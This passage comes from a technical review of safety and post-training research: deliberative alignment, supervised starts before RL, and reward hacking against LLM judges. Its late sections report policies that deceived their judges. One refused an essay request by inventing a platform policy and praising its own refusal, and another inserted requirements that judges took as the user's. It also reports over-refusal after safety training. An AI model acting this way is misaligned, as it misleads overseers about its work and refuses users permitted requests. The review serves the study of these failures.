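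In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the demonstrations and kept only the final answers, which were mostly short refusals. They trained reasoning models and ordinary chat models on each version. The table gives the average share of safe responses.

| Model | Before SFT | Answers only | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 54.1% | 90.3% |
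| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 55.7% | 89.5% | 94.6% |
| Ordinary Qwen 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Ordinary Qwen 7B | 80.7% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Ordinary Llama 8B | 85.0% | 97.7% | 91.4% |

For the three reasoning models, training on answers alone produced 34%, 71% and 87% of the full improvement. The ordinary models did better without the reasoning. On these benchmarks, a model can become much safer from demonstrations that don't mention any rules. The smallest reasoning model did need the reasoning, but removing it took away both the policy citations and the habit of thinking before answering, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two the model needed.

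The benchmarks also favor any training that makes refusal more common. All 1,000 STAR-1 requests were harmful, and two models trained on them answered only 68.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Adding 915 harmless examples raised this to 78.1% but lowered the safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%. Some of the original safety gain probably came from refusing too readily, which a model can do without knowing a policy's exceptions.

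### Seven teachers with the same policies

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested both the supervised stage and RL on a larger scale. They used STAR-1's pool of 41,000 requests and seven teacher models, which were QwQ-32B and six smaller reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each teacher answered with the safety policies in its prompt, and Llama Guard, which classifies responses as safe or unsafe, filtered the answers. They then used SFT to train six student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the filtered answers.

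Some of the students then went through GRPO, with Llama Guard supplying the reward. The next table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, calculated from the results for individual models. The first two columns average over five students, each paired with all seven teachers. The last two average over the twelve student-teacher pairs that also went through GRPO.

| Benchmark | Before SFT | After SFT | After SFT (twelve pairs) | After GRPO (same pairs) |
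|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 37.3% | 24.5% | 24.2% | 23.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 35.6% | 24.9% | 21.8% | 23.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 33.1% | 20.6% | 16.0% | 15.1% |

SFT cut the success rate by roughly a third. GRPO barely changed the averages, but individual results moved sharply in both directions. With the same 8B teacher, GRPO lowered the WildJailbreak rate from 26.5% to 10.2% for Qwen 1.5B and raised it from 11.0% to 34.1% for Llama 1B. In these results, GRPO doesn't seem to reliably refine the use of rules the model has already learned. The run was short and the models were small, though, so larger models with more RL might behave differently.

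The choice of teacher mattered a lot. Before SFT, 29.7% of StrongREJECT requests succeeded against Qwen 14B. SFT lowered that rate to 4.4% with the 8B Llama teacher but raised it to 44.4% with QwQ-32B. Both teachers had the same policies in their prompts, so access to the rules can't explain the difference. It must come from how the teachers reasoned and answered, how well their reasoning and answers suited the student, or which responses passed the filter.

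Format explains at least some of the damage to other skills. After SFT with the smallest teacher, Qwen 1.5B scored 12.6% on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, where guessing would give about 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. GRPO raised the score to 40.9%, although its reward concerned safety.

After training, the students kept some unsafe behavior from their original models. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight responses to each harmful request and found that, in many cases where the first response was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe responses were closer to the original model than the safe ones were, in both token probabilities and internal representations.

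The researchers used this pattern to choose, from eight responses, the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. After SFT, this cut the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 28% on DAN, 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT. After GRPO, the average cuts were 22%, 35% and 48%. The students could often produce a safe answer but didn't do so consistently, and GRPO had not removed the old tendency.

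A model can learn to mention a policy in its reasoning without choosing a relevant one. A user asked a trained Qwen 1.5B how a fictional scientist might make a virus more dangerous. In one sample, the model refused. In another, it considered its policy on harassment and hate speech, which had nothing to do with the danger, found no violation, and decided to comply.

### Long rules against cases

A developer can also express a policy through examples of how it applies. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* compares a long set of rules with a short general instruction plus a few illustrative cases. Can Jin, Rui Wu and their colleagues first put each version in the prompt and told the model to reason about safety before it answered.

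They then attacked the models with PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. Against Llama 3 8B, which is not a reasoning model, the attack succeeded 44% of the time without guidance, 78% with the long rules and 72% with cases. Against Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, the rate fell from 84% without guidance to 56% with the rules and 48% with cases. Knowing the rules seems to help a model little if it can't apply them well, although the instruction to reason first may have contributed to Llama's higher rates.

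The long rules also made all the models less helpful on harmless requests. The researchers suggest that the models focused too much on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

In the training experiments, the models got no extra guidance in the prompt at test time. The researchers used SFT to train three models on the same 500 harmful requests, each with a different kind of response: plain refusals, reasoning from the long rules, or reasoning from the short instruction with cases. They trained a fourth model with RL on 500 harmful requests from the same source. The table gives attack success rates for PAIR and PAP, which disguises requests with persuasive pretexts.

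| Training | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| SFT, plain refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| SFT, long rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| SFT, cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| RL, cases | 20.4% | 8.1% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

Cases did better than long rules in every column, though by little more than a point against PAIR on Deepthought. The filtering, if anything, favored the rules, because GPT-4o had screened the rule-based responses, while the case-based set still included some that complied with harmful requests. But the two versions also differed in length and detail, so a short set of rules without cases might have done just as well.

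Plain refusals, with no rules or reasoning, gave by far the best protection on Deepthought. But the models also refused many harmless requests, which made them much less helpful. Attack success alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has learned a policy.

The RL version, which is more informative, used no demonstrations, but its training prompts contained the short instruction and the cases. A response scored −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a refusal with reasoning. Compared with SFT on cases, RL lowered every attack rate and caused fewer unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, Llama answered 88.0% of harmless prompts before training, 85.2% after SFT and 89.1% after RL. Deepthought answered 88.8%, 86.6% and 91.2%.

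This avoids the problem raised by the original argument, because a developer who wants the model to sample reasoning about a policy can put the policy in the prompt during RL, with no supervised stage. The model may come to depend on a prompt it won't have when deployed, but these models still did well without the cases in their prompts.

### Separating the rules from the format

In most of these experiments, demonstrations that cite a policy also teach the model to reason first, refuse more often and write like its teacher. The teacher's style can have a large effect. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training on another model's reasoning can damage a student's abilities, while training on the student's own rewrites of that reasoning preserves them.

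That may be why STAR-1's reasoning models lost so little performance. R1 wrote the demonstrations, and these models had already learned to reason from R1. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, by contrast, Qwen 14B lost about half of its score on general tests after learning from the smallest teacher. *Beyond SFT* also finds that the safety benefit of SFT depends heavily on the dataset and often comes with weaker reasoning.

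Comparing training with and without a supervised start doesn't separate these effects either. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that a 1.5B model earned higher rewards throughout safety RL if it had first learned structured safety reasoning through SFT. That supports a supervised start, but the higher rewards could come from the structure, the safety content or both.

Demonstrations can also teach a model to use rules without memorizing them. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) first uses SFT to train the model to check answers against a specification that stays in its prompt, then applies GRPO. A model trained this way might apply an unfamiliar policy well when it is in the prompt but be unable to recall it otherwise.

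A cleaner experiment would use an invented policy that no model could guess from common norms. Some of its rules would determine which of several ordinary responses to give, and others would require specific content, such as the name of an office. Five copies of one model would get different preparation and then identical RL, in which a judge with access to the policy scores only the answers.

| Copy | Preparation before RL |
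|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Demonstrations with careful reasoning but no policy |
| C | The same demonstrations, with reasoning that cites the policy |
| D | The same demonstrations, with reasoning that cites an irrelevant policy |
| E | Documents about the policy, then the demonstrations given to B |

The model would write all the reasoning itself, to rule out any effect of a teacher's style. The requests, final answers and length of reasoning would be the same for B, C and D. For E, the researchers could write documents from a short description of the policy and mix them in equal parts with ordinary pretraining text, as Baines and colleagues did. The other copies would need the same amount of ordinary text, so that E had no advantage from extra training.

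The tests would include policy exceptions absent from both the demonstrations and the RL prompts, along with harmless requests to detect excessive refusal. If A caught up with C on the rules for choosing between ordinary responses, the judge would be enough to teach those rules. If B and D did as well as C everywhere, the benefit of policy-based demonstrations would come from the reasoning format. If C did better only on the new exceptions, the written rules would matter mainly for generalization. If E matched C on those exceptions, the model would need to know the rules, but the demonstrations wouldn't have to contain them.

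## Does a supervised start help or limit the reinforcement learning that follows?

Developers have to decide how much supervised training to run before RL, if any. DeepSeek skipped it for R1-Zero, and Meta cut it back for Llama 4, but most developers keep it. Demonstrations can make good responses frequent enough for RL to reinforce, and put them in a form that a verifier or judge can score. But imitation can also make the policy's samples more alike and keep them close to its teachers' habits, which leaves RL with fewer alternatives to compare.

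Experiments have found that a supervised start can either help or limit the reinforcement learning that follows. The effect seems to depend mostly on how capable the starting model is and how narrow and repetitive the demonstrations are.

### When RL fails without demonstrations

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tried to teach Llama-3.2-Vision-11B a card game called GeneralPoints, in which the model has to combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. When they applied RL directly to the base model, no run improved. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier couldn't extract an answer, so there was nothing to reward. RL worked once SFT had taught the model the output format.

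A milder version of this happens when the samples are readable but all about equally bad. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training Llama to write formal models of business processes. Without SFT on the task, syntactic quality stayed at about 0.66 during RL, roughly 0.26 below the result with SFT. Ranking uniformly poor samples against each other gave the model mostly noise to learn from. SFT added only about 0.05 to pragmatic quality, which was already 0.89 without it, so the demonstrations helped most with the notation.

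For agents that use tools, a cold start can make RL more stable even when it doesn't improve final accuracy. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) finds that search agents reach about the same final accuracy with or without one. But RL from the base model sometimes collapsed partway through, after which the model wrote garbled commands that the system couldn't run. This never happened after a cold start. *ACLArena* (2026) also reports that RL on search tasks without SFT reduced the share of validly formatted responses.

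A cold start can matter more on harder tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) reports that half of the research-agent papers it tabulates skip the cold start for simplicity. WebSailor, one of the papers that kept it, compared training with and without a cold start on complex web tasks where rewards were extremely rare. The model with a cold start finished with much higher scores.

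Running SFT first can also expose bugs before RL starts. *What Broke & Why* recommends it as a test of the whole training pipeline, because mistakes in the data or masking show up quickly in an SFT loss curve but can stay hidden in the noise of RL for hundreds of steps.

In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train three small models to reason in the language of the question, which could be French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai. Only the weakest, DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, got a cold start, because it was much worse at writing in these languages than Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. To create the demonstrations, the team had the larger Qwen3-8B answer English questions in the target language and kept the responses that were correct and stayed in that language.

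Before training, the DeepSeek model reasoned in the question's language in 19% of its responses to a mathematics benchmark, and the Qwen3 models almost never did. These rates would have suggested giving the cold start to the Qwen3 models instead of the DeepSeek model. Yet after RL, without any demonstrations, the Qwen3 models reasoned in the question's language almost every time. They could already write in these languages and only had to learn to do it by default. To judge whether a model needs a cold start, a developer should therefore look at what it can do when the prompt asks for the behavior.

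Liu and colleagues didn't try the weak model without a cold start, so we don't know how badly it would have done. The cold start wasn't enough by itself. When RL rewarded the model only for correct answers, it went back to other languages, and just 1.3% of its responses stayed in the language of the question.

Their method also includes a substitute for demonstrations. When every response to a problem was wrong, the team added a hint to the prompt, the opening of one of the model's own correct English solutions, and sampled again. This produced at least one correct response for 70% to 80% of these problems. On Qwen3-1.7B, adding hints raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 44.1% to 46.5% when the model was tested without them. The hints depend on the model being able to solve the problem in English, so they wouldn't help with a skill the model lacks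 altogether.

### Does SFT memorize?

The best-known evidence that SFT narrows a model also comes from Chu and colleagues. They started from a model that had already been through some SFT, continued with either more SFT or RL using the same amount of computing power, and then tested the models under changed rules. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10 during training, but now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In V-IRL, a city navigation task, the model had learned to move by compass direction and now had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule in both tasks.

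| Test with changed rules | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In every case, more SFT made the model worse than it had been at the start. After far too much SFT, RL couldn't restore the model's performance under the new rules, and the model kept applying the old ones. This is probably the paper's most troubling result for cold starts, because it means that RL can't always repair the damage from SFT.

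RL's gain depended partly on the verifier, though, which gave the model feedback on each attempt and let it try again. RL raised accuracy under the new card rules by 5.99 points with ten verification steps, but by only 0.48 points with one.

The demonstrations also did little to teach the model to use the rules in the prompt. If every training prompt counts a king as 10, a model can reach a low loss without using the sentence that states this rule. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the prompts during SFT, and their models then followed new instructions well. Adding chains of thought to the demonstrations helped with harder versions of the tasks, such as card games with five cards. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on their benchmarks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise points out that Chu and colleagues had trained without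 long chains of thought.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised its average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse. But RL had sampled eight responses per problem, so SFT had much less data to learn from.

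The team then enlarged the SFT dataset in steps. SFT came close to RL when it used as many correct solutions as RL had sampled, about 39,000. It matched RL when the team added about 98,000 incorrect solutions, making the dataset as large as RL's full set of samples. Many of the incorrect solutions probably contained useful steps, which would explain why they helped. The larger datasets also included more of the rarely used solution methods, which the trained models then used on other tasks.

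Solutions from an RL-trained copy of the model worked better than solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mix of the two worked best. At full size, a mix with 90% from the RL-trained copy generalized better than RL. This weakens the claim that SFT can only memorize, but it doesn't make RL unnecessary, since RL produced the model that wrote most of the best data.

Some of the gap between the methods may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. After SFT on the Qwen3-14B solutions, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score much higher, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form.

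These results suggest that memorization comes mostly from narrow demonstrations and less from the supervised loss. A cold start that covers varied prompts and several ways of solving each problem should therefore do less damage than one that repeats a single pattern.

### Why the best SFT score can lead to a worse model

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested on mathematics whether a developer with several SFT models should choose the one with the highest benchmark score for RL. They used more than a million GPU-hours to train hundreds of models, based on Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B, with SFT and then GRPO with a verifier. In one set of Llama runs, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

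Short examples were one reason. Mistral improved faster during SFT on the shortest solutions than on randomly chosen ones, but it performed significantly worse after RL. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly, but Kang and colleagues think such solutions teach it less of the difficult reasoning that RL could build on.

Repeating the SFT data can also raise the SFT score without improving the model after RL. Mistral's SFT score kept rising through four passes over the same data, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. Eight passes gave a better SFT score than two but a visibly worse final model. With the same computing budget, though, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

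For Qwen3, by contrast, SFT improved the score substantially, but adding more examples made no difference to the result after RL, and repeating them made that result worse. A developer who cared only about this model's final mathematics score could have skipped SFT.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. The first is the loss on demonstrations held out from training. When a model repeats the same data too often, this loss climbs even while the benchmark score improves, and models with a higher loss gain less from RL. The other is *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses to a question are correct, the estimate for that question is

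$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The team sampled 256 responses per question and set $k$ to 64. A question that the model gets right 4 times out of 256 scores 1.6% on Pass@1 (ordinary accuracy) but 69% on Pass@64. Rare successes therefore raise Pass@64 substantially, and RL can make them common.

Suppose one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving each question on any attempt. The first has the higher accuracy, 50% against 30%, but its Pass@64 is also 50%, and RL cannot improve it because all the samples in each group get the same reward. The second has a Pass@64 of almost 100%, and nearly every group of sixteen samples will contain both right and wrong answers.

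The table shows how well each measure ranked the SFT models by their eventual score after RL. A value of 1 would be a perfect ranking.

| Difference between the SFT runs | Model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | not usable | 0.94 |
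| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | not usable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss doesn't work for comparing different datasets, because a model predicts text better when that text resembles its training data. Pass@64 avoids this problem but requires at least 64 long responses per question. Generating them takes a lot of compute, though still much less than running RL on every candidate.

Other studies support the warning about too much SFT. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), agents learned to navigate screens with RL after one to five passes of SFT. The agent with one pass began RL with a lower reward but learned faster and finished highest. In *SPEAR* (2026), Qwen3-4B did best on MATH when 30% of the data went to SFT and the rest to RL. Since more data for SFT meant less for RL, the worse results above 30% could be due to either change.

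Habits copied from the teacher can also carry over into RL. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) compares three starting points for 300 steps of RL on a 4-billion-parameter agent: the base model, a model trained on an expert's solutions, and a model trained on written critiques. The model trained on solutions earned higher rewards than the base model on the training tasks but did no better on new ones. The researchers suspect that it had copied patterns specific to the training tasks and that RL then amplified them. The model trained on critiques did about 5% better on new tasks than either of the others, so the problem was the kind of supervision, not the supervised start itself.

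*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a remedy, which is to weight the SFT loss according to how the model's own probabilities for a text compare with those of the model that wrote it. This is meant to prepare the model for the kinds of response it will sample during RL. The method raised the chance of solving a 2025 AIME problem within eight attempts by up to 30 percentage points after RL. This seems to conflict slightly with the finding that short examples prepared the model badly, even though they were also close to its own writing. Perhaps demonstrations should resemble the model's own writing but contain problems that it finds difficult.

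### Dividing a budget between the two stages

Demonstrations and comparisons both cost money, so the practical question is often how many of each to buy. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for a range of good splits instead of a single best one. Let $r$ be the share of examples that goes to SFT and $P(r)$ the final score. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the acceptable splits are

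$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \left\{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\right\}$$

This range was wide. With a tolerance of 10%, it covered 55% to 75% of all possible splits on most tasks. Splits that worked on a small model usually worked on a larger one from the same family too, which led the team to a simple rule:

1. Take the smallest model in the family and train it with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the full budget spent on SFT.
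2. Choose a tolerance between 5% and 10%, and find the splits that stay within it.
3. Use the midpoint of that range for the large model.

Suppose the small model scores 60, 74, 76, 73 and 66 at the five splits. With a 5% tolerance, any score above 72.2 is acceptable, so the range runs from 25% to 75% and the rule gives a split of 50%. With a budget of 10,000 examples, the developer would buy 5,000 for each stage.

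In tests on Llama and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the rule chose an acceptable split in 94.3% of cases with a 5% tolerance and 97.1% with a 10% tolerance. These rates are less impressive than they look, because the rule can easily choose an acceptable split when a wide range of splits qualifies. A 5% tolerance can also allow a large loss. On a score of 80, it allows a loss of 4 points, about ten times what RLVR added to the 8B Tulu 3 model's average score.

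The rule applies to a limited range of cases. Wang and colleagues studied models with up to 14 billion parameters and mostly used budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples. Results with fewer than 5,000 examples were too erratic to use. They trained and tested each model on the same kind of task, and they warn that the pattern may not hold when general training data has to transfer to a new kind of task. Most runs used DPO for the second stage. Runs with GRPO showed the same pattern with more noise.

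The study gives some support to both sides. On mathematics, giving SFT none of the budget consistently did worse than the other splits, but among those the exact share mattered little. Kang and colleagues found large effects because they varied which examples the model saw during SFT and how often. Those choices probably matter more than whether SFT gets 40% or 60% of the budget.

### From mathematics to conduct that a judge scores

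Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, games and search, where a program can check the answer. The mechanism should carry over to judge-based RL, since the policy still learns from comparisons among its own samples. If SFT has made those samples nearly identical, a judge has as little basis for ranking them as a verifier does.

The measurements carry over less well to judge-based RL. Pass@64 works when a verified answer is correct, but with a judge, the highest-scoring of 64 responses may just be the one that best exploits the judge's mistakes. Variety is also less clearly desirable. A developer wants a model to try many approaches to an equation, but doesn't want it to vary in whether it reveals how to make a weapon. But such variation gives the judge something to penalize during RL, so the best amount before RL could be higher than anyone would accept in a finished model.

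Tied samples cause trouble in judge-based RL. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, used RL to improve medical conversations. A general-purpose language model checked each response against a list of written criteria, and the reward was the sum of the weights of the criteria the response met. Criteria describing unsafe or misleading behavior had negative weights. Responses to the same case often received identical scores, which left GRPO with no score differences to learn from. The team skipped those groups and made sampling more random between training stages to get more varied responses. After training on about 2,000 conversations, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on a hard medical benchmark rose from 7.0 to 27.5. That model had already been through instruction tuning, so the result doesn't show whether the same RL would have worked on a base model.

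*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* gives a more direct test of how much SFT to run before RL. It compares light SFT, three passes at a low learning rate, with heavy SFT, six passes at a rate about three times as high. Both versions then went through RL, in which a moderation model scored answers to harmful prompts and a reward model scored answers to harmless ones. The model given heavy SFT had a worse trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. The lightly trained model gave more varied responses, which let it explore more helpful ways of answering harmless prompts. Since the researchers changed both the learning rate and the number of passes, we can't tell which caused the worse trade-off.

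Too little SFT can also cause problems. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that starting RL from the base model or from an early SFT checkpoint led to reward hacking, in which the reward rose while the success rate stayed low. Some behaviors are also too unusual for a model to discover by itself. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) describes a method that trains a vision-language model to review its first answer against a safety policy and then revise it. On the attack that RL alone handled worst, the model gave safe responses 59.5% of the time after RL alone, 90.5% after SFT alone and 97.0% after both.

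When demonstrations teach conduct, a developer also has to check that RL preserves it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes an agent that handles prescription refill requests. SFT taught it to ask more questions before deciding. This helped with high-risk patients but wasted effort on simple cases, and the agent's overall score fell from 0.386 to 0.318. RL then raised the total reward, largely by making the agent more efficient. But by an early checkpoint, ordinary GRPO had cut the agent's score on high-risk cases from 0.195 to −0.007, a loss visible only in the separate figures for those patients. A version of GRPO with finer credit assignment still scored 0.205 on the same cases at a comparable point in training.

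## Does reward from a judge produce robust behavior or only behavior the judge likes?

On the optimistic view, judge-based RL gives a model practice in applying the rules instead of copying answers. High-scoring responses to thousands of different prompts have little in common except that they follow the rules, so training should strengthen rule-following, which should carry over to new prompts.

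But those responses also share any features that the judge wrongly scores as following the rules. Suppose a judge applying a privacy rule gives slightly higher scores to responses that mention privacy. A model can raise its score by withholding a stranger's home address, or by adding a sentence about how much privacy matters. The added sentence raises the score on every prompt, even when the rest of the response breaks the rule. If the model comes to rely on it, the reward rises without any improvement in privacy, which is *reward hacking*.

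### Measuring reward hacking

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run of about 700 training steps against DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model. The reward rose within a range of roughly 3 to 5, while the share of Codeforces programming problems the model solved on the first attempt fell within a range of roughly 36% to 28%. DeepSeek blames biases in the reward model, and it limited this kind of reward to 400 steps in R1's training.

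The reward model was trained only on prompts that didn't require reasoning, so a drop in programming skill is indirect evidence about its judgment. The drop shows that another skill can get worse while the reward rises, but not whether the policy model's answers to everyday questions got worse.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a more direct test. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers prompts unlike those in training. The judge that supplies the training reward grades each answer, and so does a stronger judge from a different model family. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the fraction of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects. A gap that widens during training is a warning sign, because a fixed bias, such as one judge being stricter, would produce only a constant gap.

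This test works only if answers that fool the training judge don't also fool the stronger one.

### Training against weaker judges, scoring with a stronger one

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared many judges in this way. The stronger judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned from about 164,000 examples to predict its scores. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

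The policies were three Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. All had already been post-trained, so they had a supervised start.

Ordinary judges, which give a score without reasoning first, all failed to produce robust behavior. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, even on new prompts, but by the end of training gpt-oss-120b rated all of them poorly. Larger judges generally delayed the decline in gpt-oss-120b's ratings and allowed a higher peak before it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the decline.

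The reasoning judges wrote a chain of thought before scoring. They were first trained with a cold start of SFT to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then with RL that rewarded them for matching its scores. With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the scores still declined, but less severely.

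The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses (100 is perfect agreement) and how the policies trained with those judges turned out.

| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, ordinary | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, ordinary, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained with RL only | 86.0 | Fell |
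| 4B, reasoning, with SFT and RL | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, with SFT and RL | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not reliably predict the results of training against that judge. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed most of the five, but policies still learned to exploit it. The 4B reasoning judge agreed least, but policies trained against it earned high scores. This is probably because agreement was measured on a fixed set of responses written by other models, whereas RL searches for new responses that the judge overrates and can find weaknesses even in a judge that is right about nearly all of the fixed set.

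Longer reasoning by the judge also helped. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens before scoring. Reward hacking was worst with the shortest reasoning, and on average only the longest reasoning produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated very highly.

### What the high scores were for

Up to this point, the experiment looks like a success for reasoning judges. Then Liu and colleagues read the responses.

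In one example, the user requested at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It added a line that appeared to mark the end of the response, praised its own refusal as correct, and made up a policy banning what the user had requested. gpt-oss-120b treated the policy as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The Llama model used this strategy consistently across the roughly 100 responses the researchers inspected.

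The judge's instructions already prohibited such tricks, because policies had used similar ones in early experiments. The researchers added rules against this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect it.

The trick also worked on a different judge and kind of test. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares two responses. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two Qwen policies didn't match its results.

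Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, within two points of OpenAI's o3 on both. The policy added requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if they came from the user.

For these Llama policies, then, the high scores mostly measured skill at deceiving judges. The reasoning judges had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, so outputs that deceived them would plausibly deceive gpt-oss-120b too. The other judges may have had weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b didn't share. If so, the reasoning judges seemed better partly because the deceptive strategies that policies learned from them transferred better to gpt-oss-120b. The two-judge test would have missed the problem because both scores rose together.

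The experiment used small policies and a single judge as the only source of reward. Commercial recipes usually combine a judge with verifiers and train on many kinds of task, which should make any single trick earn less reward, so the result may not apply to released models. But it shows that a high score from a strong judge, even one not used in training, isn't enough to rule out this behavior.

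### Stopping early and giving the judge something to check

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the policy learns to exploit a serious weakness in the judge. A limit of 400 steps, like DeepSeek's, would have ended the Llama run well before its scores rose sharply. But the safe number of steps depends on the judge, the batch size and the learning rate, so a limit that suits one recipe may be far too high or too low for another. Stopping early also gives up any real improvement that would have come later.

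A developer can also use the most exploitable judges only where nothing better is available. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a final RL stage that covers more than 20 kinds of task and has three sources of reward:

- Rules score tasks such as following a required format. The team values their precision and says that well-designed rules prevent reward hacking.
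- Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares responses with a reference answer when a correct response could take many forms. A strict rule might reject a correct answer because of its wording.
- A reward model trained on human preferences scores responses that have no reference answer. It can handle a broader range of requests and is meant to make the model more engaging and helpful.

A reference answer would probably have made the Llama policy's trick less likely to work, because a refusal looks nothing like an essay on good habits. But for many requests, no single reference can represent all the good responses.

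A written specification can help in a similar way when the judge is scoring conduct. gpt-oss-120b had general rules about helpfulness and harmlessness but no complete list of what the platform prohibited, so it couldn't check whether the policy cited in the response existed. A judge with the full specification could see that it contained no such ban. OpenAI's reward for safe-completions, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, adds some protection because a needless refusal should score low on helpfulness however safe it is. Both protections still depend on the judge reading the response correctly.

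### Rubrics and what they leave out

A *rubric* breaks a judgment into separate criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a drug's main side effect. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion $k$, giving $s_k = 1$ if it does and $s_k = 0$ if it doesn't. With weights $w_k$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Each decision is easier than an overall rating, but judges still make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors by judges and verifiers, reports that one weak judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics, compared with 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics. Among 18 judges tested on the harder half of disputed criteria, balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

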